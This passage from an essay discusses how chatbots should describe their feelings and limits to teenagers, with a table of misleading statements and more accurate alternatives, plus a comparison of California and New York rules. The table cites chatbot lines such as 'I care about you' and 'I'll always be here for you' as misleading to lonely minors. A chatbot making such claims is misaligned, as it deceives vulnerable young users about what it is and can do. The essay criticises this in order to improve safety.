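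When a chatbot tells teenagers that nobody knows whether it has feelings, it can also explain what they can and can't conclude from its words. Without that explanation, a lonely 13-year-old may come to think that the chatbot might love her, which would arguably do more harm than a slightly overconfident denial that it has feelings.

| Common statement | What is wrong with it | A more accurate wording |
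|---|---|---|
| "I care about you" | The words are poor evidence of caring | "I can help you think about this, but kind words from me aren't the same as having a friend who cares about you" |
| "I have no feelings" | It claims more certainty than some researchers think is possible | "I'm a computer program, and when I write something kind, that doesn't show that I feel anything" |
| "I know exactly how you feel" | The chatbot has only the user's words and perhaps some earlier chats | "I can only go by what you've told me, and I may have misunderstood" |
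| "I'll always be here for you" | The company can change the chatbot or shut it down | "I can often reply late at night, but I can't come to you if you're in danger" |

The wordings in the last column would be true whatever researchers eventually conclude about AI feelings. They also give a teenager information she can act on. If she knows that a chatbot can't come to her, she has a reason to call someone who can, but she would have to work out for herself what a statement about its inner life means for her.

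California's new rules would allow these wordings, since companies must try to stop a chatbot from claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human" but don't have to make it deny having feelings. New York's stricter law forbids features that deceive minors about a chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature", which assumes that chatbots aren't sentient. A chatbot might break that law by accurately telling a 14-year-old that scientists disagree about AI feelings. The reminder that kind words don't show feelings looks safer, because it doesn't suggest that the chatbot might be sentient.

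Teenagers may not understand these sentences as intended. Adam's Law requires companies to test, by January 2028, whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. In the same sessions, companies could show children several ways the chatbot could describe itself and ask what they think it feels, what it can do for them and whom they would tell if they were in trouble. If a child reads "that doesn't show that I feel anything" and still thinks the chatbot is secretly fond of her, the wording has failed, even if it is accurate.
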